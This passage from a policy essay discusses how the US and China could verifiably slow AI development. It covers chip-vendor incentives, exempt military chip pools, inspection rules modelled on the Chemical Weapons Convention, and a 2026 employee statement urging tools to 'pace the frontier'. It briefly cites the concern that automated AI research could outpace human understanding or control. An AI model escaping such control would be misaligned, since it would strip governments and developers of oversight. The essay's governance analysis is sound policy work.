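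Public opinion might give Congress some room to make concessions. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an AP-NORC poll in which 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast. But people who want slower AI might still oppose having Chinese inspectors in Texas.

The vendors have mixed interests. Nvidia would like to sell in China and would welcome a law against kill switches, but it would have to open its firmware to a government whose companies compete with it. It also has less to gain than before, because China's share of its revenue has reportedly fallen from over 20% to about 5%, as Fudan University notes. Google and Amazon keep most of the chips they design, so permission to sell more to China would do little for them, and they would still have to admit inspectors and reassure their customers. Washington might have to pay them for the disruption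 or require them by law to cooperate.

Military secrecy is a problem for any package. American intelligence agencies and the armed forces use advanced AI, and neither they nor the Chinese army will let a rival record their traffic. Exempting military sites completely would create an obvious place to hide a forbidden training run. The two governments could instead each exempt a fixed number of chips. At the speed assumed in the example rule, 10,000 chips would need about 289 days to reach 10²⁶ operations. That would leave time for other intelligence to raise suspicion, but the risk would still be too large to ignore. Each side would therefore need some evidence that the other's exempt group hadn't grown, perhaps from its power supply and a count of the chips that went in.

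When Congress wrote the Chemical Weapons Convention into US law in 1998, it let the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and prohibited inspectors from taking samples out of the country. A similar ban on removing samples in an AI agreement would stop Beijing from shipping chips from Texas to a Chinese laboratory. Chinese experts would have to take the chips apart in the United States, with equipment they had brought or inspected. If the president could also refuse visits, Beijing would surely demand the same right.

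### The developers' request

The strongest American pressure for verification tools has come from inside the AI companies. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading developers published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, in which they asked Washington to back international work on technical and governance tools that would let governments "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). The signers worry that AI systems that do AI research could speed up progress "beyond our ability to understand or control" the results (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026).

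The statement had 1,324 signatures when Willison, a software developer and blogger, described it. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki; Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its co-founder Jack Clark; and Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence. They wanted governments to have the tools before needing them, according to Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development*. They did not ask for an immediate pause.

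The request matters because these people run or work for the companies that inspectors would visit. Reliable verification would also address a worry that the US government has stated. Cankaya and colleagues quote Vice President JD Vance saying that he didn't know whether America should pause dangerous AI development, partly because China might not pause too.

Chinese readers have reasons for doubt, however. In May, Anthropic called for measures to slow China's AI development, and in September Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world. Someone can consistently want both export controls and a verified slowdown, but Beijing may suspect that the slowdown is another way to keep China behind. Applying the tools to American data centres first would make that suspicion easier to dispel.

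Research is the easiest part of the request to grant. The Washington think tank IFP recommends using the bilateral AI dialogue to prepare verification measures. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) draws on the history of nuclear verification to propose an exchange between verification experts, and advises doing the technical work even when a political opening looks unlikely. The exchange could start with a network tap and a few old Nvidia chips that each side bought for itself, so neither would have to reveal a design. The spending ban that restricts the White House science office doesn't name the Commerce Department's centre for evaluating frontier models, so the centre could be the American host.
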